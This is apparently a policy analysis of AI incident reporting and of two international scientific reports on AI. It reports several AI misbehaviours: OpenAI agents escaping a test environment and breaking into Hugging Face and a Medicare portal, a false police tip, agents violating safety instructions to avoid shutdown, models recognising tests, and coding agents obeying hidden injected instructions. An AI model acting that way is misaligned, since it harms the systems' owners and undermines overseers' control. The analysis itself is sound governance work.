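- The OECD monitor could not record the breach until the press reported it in September. An OECD blog post by Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, links to a monitor entry on the recent escapes of AI agents, and the entry's address carries the date 8 October 2026, almost 16 weeks after the break-in. The monitor may have an earlier entry on Medicare alone.
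- OpenAI arguably kept to Action 4 of the Hiroshima code, because it did report the incident and the code sets no deadline.
- Australia's AI Safety Institute, the body best placed to understand the agent's behaviour, was among the last to hear.
- Under the EU code, a report on a serious cybersecurity breach would have been due around 17 August. The duty probably did not apply, since the agent was internal, the victim was outside the EU and the harm was minor. Even if it had applied, the report would have gone to Brussels, and the AI Act does not oblige the AI Office to warn Canberra.
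- A report to California would have been due by 27 August at the latest, but the breach does not seem to fit any of the four kinds of incident. Because the state keeps reports confidential, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one as a precaution.
- The White House made its demand a month after OpenAI's email. It would have covered the breach as an incident "involving" a company's model, although the statement is mostly about protecting American systems and citizens.

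No law required OpenAI to tell Australia about the breach. According to HeadTopics, the breach broke no current Australian law, and the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they could decide for themselves whether to notify and that they would welcome a law, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

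In August, OpenAI should probably have reported directly to Australia's national cybersecurity authorities, with a copy to the AI Safety Institute. It could have done so without any new rule or international body. The OECD's form would have been useful afterwards to record the case so that other countries could compare it with their own, but reporting to an international collector is not a substitute for telling the victim.

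### Why discovery takes longer than reporting

OpenAI's decisions caused some of the delay in the Medicare case, but more of it came from the company not knowing about the breach. Up to 54 days passed between the breach and OpenAI's internal record of it, and at least 29 more passed before the email. A legal deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened only the second period.

The break-in at Hugging Face went differently because the company noticed it. According to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*, about 700 OpenAI agents took part while trying to complete a test of their hacking skills. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to a technical report it published in August.

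| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the affected organisation knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, without the developer's help |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | September, from an email of 10 September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | Late September | Early October |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | Late September | 8 October |

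Google also took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May, according to TechRadar. In three of the four cases in the table, the affected organisation learned of the problem from the developer, or after the developer did. Hugging Face is a technology company with a strong interest in its own security. A police tip line or a statistics office is less likely than Hugging Face to recognise that a visitor is an AI agent, so a system that relies on victims to report would miss many cases.

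The OECD monitor could record the Hugging Face attack at once, because the attack was public before anyone knew who was behind it. California's fourth category came closer to applying than it did in the Medicare case, because OpenAI's agents had escaped a controlled test environment. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the agents deceived the company in doing so, and whether that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The EU's five-day deadline might have applied if the agents used a model covered by the Act. But Hugging Face already knew about the attack, so a report would mainly have served to warn others.

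Hugging Face's announcement led OpenAI to search its old records, which is how the Medicare breach came to light. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed break-ins by their own models. In September OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, together with six more incidents, according to Wheatley's *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (2026). This is some evidence that a public report encourages companies to look for and report more incidents, although public anger may have had as much effect.

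### Australia's new rules

After the Medicare breach, the Australian government ordered a rapid review by officials from several agencies, including the Australian AI Safety Institute. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of its recommendations. He published the recommendations but not the findings behind them.

Under Recommendation 3 of the review, the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The review creates no duty and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), although news reports often described the result as mandatory reporting. Albanese has gone further than the review, promising mandatory reporting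 in a bill planned for 2027 and a safety regulator that can impose large penalties. He also said that national AI standards due by the end of 2026 would set out how companies should notify the government.

The Australian government is considering a separate criminal offence of failing to prevent harm, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. A developer could commit it if its model did something harmful and the developer had not taken reasonable steps to stop this. According to HeadTopics, companies that report incidents in time are expected to get some protection from penalties, but the government has not said what the deadline will be.

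These plans would fill the gap that the Medicare case exposed. They would cover the model's behaviour as well as the damage it does, bind the developer, and inform the government whose system the agent entered. They would not have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner. A deadline also achieves little if staff check the inbox for reports only once a day, so Australia needs a contact point with people on duty as much as it needs a law.

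In November the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in UK rules in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). A planned British law would require essential services such as hospitals and water companies to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The duty would fall on the victims, who may not know that an AI agent was responsible.

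If each country writes its own reporting rule, a developer whose agents enter systems in several countries will have to meet several deadlines and definitions. Lehane said that some governments want a thorough analysis and others want to know as soon as the company does. OpenAI currently notifies those affected once it is confident that an incident has occurred, which leaves the company to decide when it is confident. OpenAI supports reporting laws and, eventually, international standards. It has an interest in a single standard, though that doesn't make the argument for one wrong.

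### The price of a candid report

A good incident report explains what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards were missing. Hoefer points out that these details are also useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Companies therefore have a reason to report late and vaguely, or to classify their incidents as something else.

Governments can reduce this problem by promising leniency. In November the US task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory penalties for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, published by the software company Emergent. Australia is moving in the same direction by protecting those who report promptly. But a regulator can waive only its own penalties, so people harmed by a model could still sue. Too much leniency would also remove one of the few incentives developers have to prevent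 incidents.

### Would a Singapore pilot or an international registry add anything?

On 28 October Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, proposed a small voluntary pilot for reporting AI incidents at an online meeting of leaders on AI safety. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, participating countries would agree on common categories of incident and on what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. Wong wanted to include failures and near misses that governments and businesses encounter when using AI, many of which existing rules don't require anyone to report. He warned against building an "elaborate new international architecture" from the start.

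His model was aviation, where airlines and regulators study near misses as well as crashes. The American system can work because pilots send their reports to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. No AI body yet has a comparable role. The OECD monitor can't fill it because it relies on news reports, which don't cover near misses that nobody publicises.

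The secure exchange would therefore be new, but the OECD already published a set of common categories in February 2025. Wong said that countries should build on existing efforts. In the accounts by The Straits Times and CNA, he named Singapore's research priorities for AI safety and the UN Panel, neither of which collects incidents. Neither account reports that he mentioned the OECD's framework. In the United States, participants in a NIST workshop of more than 400 people also asked for common reporting formats, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A third or fourth set of categories would be avoidable duplication, but the pilot's members would have good reason to add questions to the OECD form about what the agent did and which controls it got past.

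On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter calling for an international body on advanced AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report. The body would set standards for containing such systems and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which should eventually become public, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The signatories also wanted developers to keep new frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, and argued that voluntary commitments were not enough.

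The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters a few days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. That may be true for incidents in Europe that cause serious harm, but the Medicare breach happened outside Europe and did not cause serious harm. A registry with members on several continents could have passed the warning to Australia.

The registry's value depends largely on whether governments would compel companies to report to it. If they did, it could hold information the OECD monitor lacks, including incidents no journalist has heard of, and independent staff could compare cases across companies. If reporting were voluntary, the registry would mostly receive what companies had already decided to disclose, which the OECD monitor can find in the news.

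## Do government test results reach the international scientific reports?

Few government test results reached the UN Panel's first report, and its reference list names no AI safety institute as an author. The Safety Report has closer ties to the institutes, because the British institute provides much of its secretariat and nine of the Network's ten members nominate an adviser to it. But the scientists who write each report work from existing research, so they generally don't have access to an institute's confidential results.

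### What the UN Panel cited

The reference list of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) has 386 entries. The table counts every entry that names a body as its author or publisher, so a paper by an organisation's staff counts only if the entry mentions the organisation. The last column counts each work once, because the Panel listed several works more than once.

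| Named author or publisher | Entries | Different works |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety institutes and the Network | 0 | 0 |
| The Safety Report | 3 | 2 |
| Epoch AI and METR | 7 | 7 |
| Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | 9 | 9 |
| OECD | 11 | 8 |

(Epoch AI is a research group that publishes data on AI progress.)

This rule misses some work by the institutes. At least three other papers seem to have authors from the British institute, although the list gives names without employers. They cover AI agents in multi-step cyberattacks, political persuasion by chatbots, and monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, co-wrote the paper on monitoring, so the Panel probably didn't need the institute to point it out. The three papers take up four of the 386 entries, or about 1%.

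The Panel did cite government sources, including the US cybersecurity and medicines agencies, a committee of Britain's House of Lords and a draft Irish law. It also suggested that building more institutes might help countries gain expertise, and it listed the Network, under a name that the members had dropped seven months earlier, among the venues where developers, governments and scientists can talk. The Panel apparently saw the institutes more as a way to build skills and a place to meet than as a source of evidence.

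Haste probably explains part of this. The Panel first met in March 2026 and had about three months to write a report that also covers crop forecasts, schools, jobs and deepfakes. Most of the report's sources therefore have nothing to do with testing advanced models. But the Panel relied heavily on companies and private research groups for the passages on what these models can do.

The count does not cover the Safety Report, which has more than 1,400 numbered sources. The 2026 edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appears to mark sources from AI companies with an asterisk, which shows readers where a claim depends on a developer's word. A similar mark for government testers would make their contribution easy to measure. The UN Panel's list does not mark either kind of source.

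### What happened to particular findings

The Panel's report cited the March 2026 paper on cyberattacks less than four months after it came out, but only to support a general remark that testers are moving from fixed question sets to tests in which a model has to act. The report left out the paper's subject, which was how far the agents got in the attacks.

The Panel did write about hacking, in a two-page account of Anthropic's Mythos model. It described a 27-year-old flaw that the model found in the OpenBSD operating system, a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, and a jump in security fixes to the Firefox browser, from 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. It cited Anthropic and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, for these examples.

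The British institute published its findings on Mythos about 11 weeks before the Panel's report. The Panel had time to use them, since its list includes a news story from 1 June. They would have given governments an assessment from a tester with no product to sell.

The Panel twice reported the persuasion study's findings that further training after a model's initial training could make it up to 51% more persuasive, and that better prompts could add another 27%. The study had appeared in *Science* in 2025, at least six months earlier. The Panel didn't say how persuasive the models were to begin with, so a reader can't tell whether 51% more persuasive means that a chatbot changes many minds or only slightly more than very few. It also didn't mention that government researchers may have been involved in the study.

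None of the Network's three joint exercises is on the Panel's list, although two of them dealt with questions that the Panel raised. Citing two academic papers, the Panel wrote that models give unsafe answers more readily in "low-resourced" languages, those with little digital text for training, than in English. The Network's multilingual exercise would have usefully qualified this claim, because testers saw some of the worst failures in Japanese and Korean, which have plenty of digital text.

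The Panel also wrote that evaluations of AI agents have problems with standardisation and reproducibility, again citing academic work. The institutes had measured one of these problems in July 2025, when they worked out how many attempts a hacking test needs before its results become stable, but the Panel did not include this finding.

Private testers' findings reached the Panel in a much more usable form. Three of the report's charts adapt data from Epoch AI, and one of these includes METR's measurements of how long a task agents can complete. The executive summary repeats the finding that this length doubles every four to seven months. Epoch and METR regularly update their public data, and anyone can plot it. The Network's exercises used different tasks and models each time, so they produced no trend to chart. This probably explains their absence better than any prejudice against governments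 does.

### How the Safety Report passes evidence on

Some evidence on government testing reached the Panel second-hand, through the Safety Report, which the United Nations report cites eight times in its text. In one of those places, which directly concerns the institutes, the Panel wrote that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that without standardised outside assessment, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The institutes know this from experience, but the Panel's source was the Safety Report.

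Detail can be lost when a summary draws on another summary. The Panel warned that advanced models might help private actors develop biological weapons, and attributed the warning to "recent evaluation standards". It cited an October 2025 update to the Safety Report, which reviews research and sets no standards. A government that took the Panel's wording literally might search the update for a standard it doesn't contain.

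The Safety Report has its own delays. Its 2026 edition came out in February, too soon to include the March paper on multi-step cyberattacks or the British institute's work on Mythos in April and its Zero Energy results in December. The writers can shorten the wait by publishing updates between editions, as they did in October 2025, and the UN Panel plans short briefs on urgent subjects for the same reason.

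The Safety Report also covers institute work other than testing. Its section on how societies can prepare for AI mentions the British institute as a funder, with grants of up to £200,000 each and up to £4 million in total.

### Secretariats, nominees and reviewers

Information passes between institutions through people as well as papers. Bengio and colleagues list a secretariat of 14, nine of them from the British institute and five from Mila, an AI research centre in Quebec. Having staff in the secretariat makes it easy for the institute to tell the writers about new work, or to arrange a conversation with the people who did it. The Crown also owns the copyright in the Safety Report.

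The secretariat does not write the report, though. No lead writer, chapter lead or other member of the writing team lists an AI safety institute as an employer. Most work at universities and research centres, and a few at organisations that study or test models, such as Epoch AI and Apollo Research. According to the report, these writers had full discretion over its content. Outsiders can't tell how much the secretariat influences what the writers read, but a team that works beside the testers probably has some influence.

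Governments have a second route through the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members comment on drafts. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a member. The countries include China, India and Brazil, which are not in the Network. The United States is the only Network member that did not nominate anyone, although many of the writers work at American universities. CAISI therefore has no official input into the Safety Report, even though most of the companies whose models it tests are American.

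The nominees gave only technical feedback. A nominee who works closely with testers could correct a mistake or suggest a published result that the writers had missed. But governments can nominate anyone they like, and a university professor may know no more about an institute's unpublished work than the writers do.

Companies have a more direct route into the Safety Report than the institutes do. Eighteen companies reviewed drafts, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and these developers could object to descriptions of how their own models behave. The institutes that had tested those models were not on the list of reviewers, but they could comment through their governments' nominees or, in the British case, through the secretariat.

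The UN Panel has no comparable links to the institutes. Its secretariat is in the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Three people from the UN's university helped with drafting, and nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies such as UNESCO, the telecommunications agency ITU and the human rights office. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain paid for the work, and of these only Japan has its own seat in the Network.

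Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel, is the strongest connection between them. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the Panel's secretariat, also appears to have been the UN's nominee to the Safety Report. To tell the UN Panel about a new result, the British institute would probably have to go through one of these two men. That could work well while they hold these posts, but it gives other institutes no clear way to reach the Panel.

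### How the OECD promotes its work at the UN

The OECD works more openly to influence UN processes. In March 2024 it sent a submission to the UN advisory body that was designing new AI institutions, and in April 2026 it sent another on the themes and structure of the Dialogue. According to the OECD, the 2024 submission contributed to the advisory body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, which was a key basis for the UN summit that adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024.

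Neither submission went to the UN Panel, but the Panel's report did refer to OECD work. After the report came out, the OECD published a guide to "each OECD contribution referenced in the report". The guide covers four contributions: an index that compares countries' AI capacity, the incident monitor, the OECD's AI policy website, and the Global Partnership on AI.

The guide doesn't match the Panel's reference list very well. Only the index and the monitor appear there. The Panel mentioned the Global Partnership in passing, under the garbled name "OECD–general purpose AI partnership", and did not cite the policy website separately. The guide also leaves out six works that the Panel did cite:

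- two papers on competition in the AI industry
- a study of which firms adopt AI
- an assessment of how 23 countries deal with disinformation
- two large international surveys of education.

The OECD probably chose the products it most wanted policymakers to use. That choice understated its influence, because the Panel drew more on the OECD's economic and education research than on its AI tools.

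None of the eight works is a test of a model, so the OECD isn't filling the gap left by the institutes. It has spent decades collecting comparable figures on many countries, which the Panel needed for its chapters on jobs, schools and the distribution of AI. The OECD also provided new research for the Safety Report. Bengio wrote in his foreword that the team had used work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in expert predictions, to give policymakers more specific scenarios.

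### What the institutes keep back

Developers decide whether an institute sees an unreleased model, and they can attach conditions. The British institute publishes only some of its results. If an institute has published nothing about a model, it may have found nothing alarming, found something it can't disclose, or never tested the model. A scientist who reviews only published results can't tell which.

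Other details stay secret for security reasons even when the institute is free to publish. Withholding them is sensible, and the Canadian institute advises it, but reviewers then can't check the conclusion. They may learn that a model gave significant help with a dangerous task, but not see the task, the answers or the comparison group.

The most serious gap may concern biological and chemical weapons. The UN Panel wrote that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous biological agents, but that the extent of the risk from non-state actors remains "poorly understood". The British institute has worked on this question through its human uplift studies, and CAISI through its tests of OpenAI's models. A few governments may therefore know some of what the Panel regards as unknown.

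The UN Panel is also limited because the General Assembly excluded military AI from its mandate. The Panel concluded that this exclusion covers the misuse of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain. The institutes don't separate civilian from military work as clearly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the Zero Energy test, for instance, and US security agencies play a large role in testing models before release. Even if these agencies were willing to share their results, the Panel might have to exclude some of the findings.

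Results on unreleased models also lose value while they wait for publication. The Panel's next annual report will inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the United Nations' *Preliminary Report*. By then, the Zero Energy results will be about five months old. GPT-5.6 Sol failed that test, and GPT-6 Astra later passed it. A yearly report that went to press between the two releases would have said that AI could not yet pass the test, and governments might have believed this for most of the following year.

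### Do the two panels have their own access to models?

The UN Panel and the team behind the Safety Report summarise existing research, and neither has its own testing laboratory or special access to models. Their members can use any publicly available model, and some may see more through their employers, but neither group can ask a developer for an unreleased model.

The Panel wanted others to have better access to developers' models and data, but did not request access for itself. It described a method in which researchers train a small program to read a model's internal activity and predict, for example, whether the model is being honest. Outsiders could do this with a closed model, whose developer keeps its inner workings private, only if the developer gave trusted evaluators deeper access. The Panel also wanted developers to give national statistical offices data to measure the effects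 of AI on jobs and productivity.

Both groups therefore depend on what others choose to publish. A direct link to the institutes would not give either group complete information, because even the British institute receives no information about how the leading models are trained.

### Should the institutes report to the UN Panel?

On the day the Panel's report came out, Rebecca Finlay, who heads Partnership on AI and co-led the session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI at the first Dialogue, called for a link between the institutes and the Panel. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) compared the present situation to regulating road safety without crash tests or an agreed definition of a car. She argued that the link would help settle "what we measure, and how we measure" more globally. She also wanted to connect the Safety Report with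 a set of research priorities from Singapore and a planned report on AI safety in the Global South.

Finlay wrote mainly about methods, which are easier to share because the Network already publishes its guidance. A formal channel for results would be more ambitious, but the Panel's own complaints support the idea. The Panel wrote that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. With such a channel, a government without an institute could learn through the Panel what ten members of the Network can find out for themselves. The Panel could also rely less on companies' accounts of their own products.

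Information could also flow from the Panel to the Network. The Panel pointed out that safeguards designed elsewhere may not fit local conditions, and gave the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. Kenya's institute had already written ten fraud tasks for the Network's exercise on agents. Panel members from countries without an institute could suggest similar tests for the Network to run.

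The most obvious objection is security, because the Panel's members include citizens of China, Russia and Iran. Each member serves in a personal capacity and has promised not to take instructions from any government, but their governments could still ask what they have seen. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked that new models be withheld even from the British institute, which suggests that the United States is unlikely to share test results with a UN panel.

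Access to unreleased models is voluntary, and developers might also stop granting it if they expected their models' weaknesses to appear in a UN report. This objection is strong for confidential results on unreleased models but much weaker for results the institutes have already published, such as the 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the Zero Energy results. Companies continued to work with the institutes after both were published.

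The hardest objection to answer concerns scientific independence, because an institute would choose which results to send and could do so for political reasons. It might report embarrassing tests of a rival country's models and withhold similar tests of its own country's. Even honest results would be a problem if the Panel could not publish the supporting evidence, because other scientists would have to trust the institute.

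The Panel already relies on companies' own claims, however. Besides Anthropic's account of Mythos, it reported that AI developers use AI to generate 75% of their new code, citing only a post by Google's chief executive. Unpublished government evidence would be no worse, but that is a better argument for labelling both kinds of evidence clearly than for accepting more of either.

The Network's joint exercises avoid most of these difficulties. The institutes ran them on models that were already public and published their methods in detail, and several governments worked on the results. The Panel could use the exercises now without any new agreement. However, the models were dated, and the exercises provide little evidence about the newest models' most dangerous abilities, which governments most need to understand.

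## Why are there two international scientific reports on AI?

There are two reports because two groups of governments asked for them separately. In 2023 the countries at the Bletchley summit asked for a quick review of the dangers of the most advanced AI, which Britain organised. In 2025 the UN General Assembly requested an assessment of AI as a whole, by experts whom every member state had a say in choosing. The second full edition of the Safety Report had come out a month before the UN Panel first met in March 2026.

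The 2026 International AI Safety Report covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but these were dropped in 2026, partly so that the report would complement the UN Panel's. The Panel's scope is much broader, with seven domains: AI science; uses in health, education, farming and research; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and child safety; and governance.

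### How each report is made

| | Safety Report (2026 edition) | UN Panel (2026 preliminary report) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The most capable general-purpose AI and its emerging risks | All non-military AI, with its opportunities and risks |
| Authors | A chair chosen by the UK, with a team of more than 30 | 40 experts, proposed by the Secretary-General and appointed by the General Assembly for three years |
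| Role of governments | Their nominees comment on drafts | They vote on the members |
| Support | UK government and Mila, a Canadian research centre | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic body |
| Timetable | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with updates between them | Preliminary report in July 2026; first full report in 2027, then yearly |
| Outside review | Specialists, then government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society | None described; wider consultation planned |
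| Policy recommendations | None | "Non-prescriptive" by mandate |

The UN chose its 40 authors from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries, according to *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026). They prepared the report in one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online.

The United Nations report shows some signs of haste, including inconsistencies that outside reviewers might have caught. The executive summary states that more than 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The chapter on the economy puts the figure at roughly 60%, counts from 1940, and makes clear that it applies only to the United States. The Panel presented the report as a baseline for consultation with outside experts, so the full report in 2027 will be a fairer test of the Panel's methods.

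Neither group is supposed to recommend policy, but the Panel has not kept strictly to that rule. It wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, that a global AI fund proposed by the UN Secretary-General "may help", and that a UN-based platform was a promising option for ongoing talks among developers, governments and scientists. The suggestions are mild, but two of them would give the UN a larger role.

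### The 2024 argument for having two

In August 2024, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues argued in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that the world needed two separate reports. The Carnegie Endowment published the paper, which grew out of a workshop Carnegie had held with AI governance researchers at Oxford.

One argument for having two reports is that no single report could be fast, technically deep, broad and acceptable to every government. Governments accept findings more readily if they helped to draft them, but their involvement slows the work and can soften the conclusions. A broad report appeals to countries that worry more about missing out on AI than about its dangers, but it has less room to cover those dangers. A report limited to peer-reviewed research excludes much of the latest evidence, which is often published elsewhere or kept inside AI companies.

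The paper therefore proposed two reports with different strengths. The UN would produce a broad one modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), with governments closely involved and a cycle of several years. In the IPCC, 195 governments approve each summary for policymakers line by line, and a full cycle usually takes five to seven years. Independent scientists would write the other at least once a year, covering only the risks of advanced AI.

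The Safety Report now largely matches the second proposal, but the UN decided against the first. Instead, the General Assembly created a yearly report by independent experts, and governments don't approve the text. Pouget and colleagues had advised against this design because they feared it would dilute the material on AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that government involvement brings.

The UN arrived at this design because governments couldn't agree on detailed rules, according to Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026) that the bloc wanted governments to have some say in the Panel's administration and more influence over the nomination of experts, while rich countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence.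 Governments therefore adopted a vague resolution that left the Panel's procedures open.

This outcome weakens the case for a separate Safety Report, which Pouget and colleagues wanted for its speed, independence and technical depth. The UN Panel is also independent of governments, at least formally, and it was faster. It produced its report in three months, while the 2026 Safety Report took about a year from the start of planning. The Panel's report came out on 1 July and used sources from as late as June, whereas the Safety Report came out in February and used evidence published before December 2025.

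The remaining argument for having both reports is that the Safety Report goes deeper, and it is a good one. The Safety Report has eight pages on loss of control and twelve on technical safeguards, and runs to nearly 150 pages before the references. The Panel covered all seven domains in fewer than 50 pages and dealt with loss of control in a few short passages. Its executive summary does raise the possibility of "catastrophic outcomes", so it didn't play the danger down, but an official who wanted to understand the evidence would need the Safety Report. Pouget and colleagues also wrote that a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable choice if only one were possible, so a UN Panel with more time and staff might eventually make the Safety Report unnecessary.

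Pouget and colleagues also wanted the narrower report to have a permanent host, and considered the network of AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, a non-governmental body that coordinates scientific organisations. None of them has taken it over, and the report still depends mainly on the British government. Coordination between the two reports also seems informal. Pouget and colleagues had suggested a signed agreement, observer seats and shared experts, but only the sharing of experts has clearly happened.

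### Do the reports reach the same conclusions?

| Question | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are capabilities growing? | Rapidly but unevenly; by 2030, progress could stall, continue or speed up | Without slowing, and possibly faster than before |
| How reliable are safeguards? | Improving, but with significant limitations | Not keeping pace with capabilities |
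| Could people lose control of AI? | Current systems lack the capabilities for this, but are improving in relevant areas | The risk grows as agents act more independently, and reliable methods of control are lacking |

The two groups largely agree about recent progress. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The Panel relied more on test scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. An index by Epoch AI that combines about 40 such tests rose by 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and 15.3 points a year after that.

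Both groups also warned readers not to trust test scores too much. The Safety Report described an "evaluation gap", in which tests often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. The Panel noted that models may have memorised the answers and that some can tell when they are being tested.

The two reports differ more about the future. The Safety Report includes four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster improvement. The Panel described a single path, from early agents to systems that improve themselves, though it noted that shortages of energy and good data were holding back progress. A government planning for several possible futures will find the Safety Report more useful.

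The Panel's conclusion on progress isn't fully independent of the Safety Report either. The Panel cited the report for the claim that capabilities were still advancing and for AI's gold-medal results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

The two reports differ on safeguards mostly because they make different comparisons. Bengio and colleagues compared safeguards with earlier ones and found that it had become harder to trick models into giving harmful answers, although users could still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. The Panel compared safeguards with the growth of capabilities, and the central warning on its United Nations web page is that safeguards cannot keep up. Both statements can be true, because safeguards can improve while capabilities grow faster.

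The Panel also reported that attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands by hiding instructions in the documents and code that the agents read. This worked in up to 84% of attempts, the highest rate in the work the Panel cited.

The reports differ most on loss of control, partly because they use the term differently. Bengio and colleagues meant AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it, and judged that current systems could not cause this. The United Nations report also refers to losing control of "one or more AI agents", which could describe a much smaller event. The Panel wrote that nobody can guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and that there was growing evidence that some had not. In laboratory tests, for example, some agents had violated safety instructions so that they would not be shut down.

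OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face soon after the Panel's report came out, and the attack fits the Panel's warning well. But it doesn't refute the Safety Report, because OpenAI regained control. The case suggests that although the Safety Report's definition makes sense for the worst outcome, it can make lesser failures look less important than they are.

The Panel's evidence on this subject is uneven. To support its claim that methods for controlling highly autonomous systems remain underdeveloped, it cited a 2015 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. That paper is important in the field, but it is too old to show how good the methods were in 2026.

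### What follows from Bengio leading both?

Bengio co-chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. He has more authority over the Safety Report, where the chair has "ultimate responsibility" for the whole text. On the Panel, he is one of 40 members who must reach broad agreement, and the members elected the co-chairs.

Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, both members of the Panel, were also senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. Balaraman Ravindran, another member, is listed as a contributor to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

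This overlap makes duplication easier to avoid, because Bengio knows what each group is planning and can steer a subject to whichever report suits it better. The split in scope didn't depend on his double role, though, since the Safety Report had adopted its narrower focus before the General Assembly appointed him to the Panel in February 2026.

Because the Panel draws on the Safety Report, agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it looks. Both describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may choose the wrong measures, while those that wait for proof may act too late. The Panel took the phrase from the Safety Report, which it cited as a source, but a minister who reads both may think that two groups of scientists reached the same view independently. Pouget and colleagues had warned that some countries might reject a UN report that relied too heavily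 on the Safety Report. The Panel's report as a whole doesn't do this, because its sources are many and varied, but its passages on advanced AI come closer.

Bengio also campaigns on policy as an individual, for example by signing the scientists' open letter of October 2026. Many scientists would agree with him, but his campaigning gives governments that dislike the findings an easy reason to dismiss both reports. If different people led the reports, an attack on one report would do less harm to the other.

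### Is the UN Panel independent?

According to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, António Guterres told the members at their first meeting that they were independent even of the UN, and that safeguards against conflicts of interest would help keep their advice impartial.

Critics doubt that this is enough. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, wrote that the Panel's claims to independence "require further substantiation". Oweke was concerned that four of the Panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology firms, some of which have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. Nobody on the Safety Report's writing team lists an AI developer as an employer, although developers do review the drafts.

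The four are a small minority, and a panel without anyone from industry would know less about how companies build AI. But the preliminary report doesn't include the members' interest disclosures. Publishing those disclosures with the full report would answer the critics better than another assurance from the Secretary-General.

The other worry is the UN's own influence. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donor money, so governments wanted to limit the UN to administrative help. They also wanted the secretariat to draw on several UN bodies, not just the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. In practice, that office provided all the named staff for coordination, fundraising and communications, while other UN bodies supplied rapporteurs and drafters. The drafters reported to the Panel on questions of content, not to the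 secretariat, which is a sensible protection.

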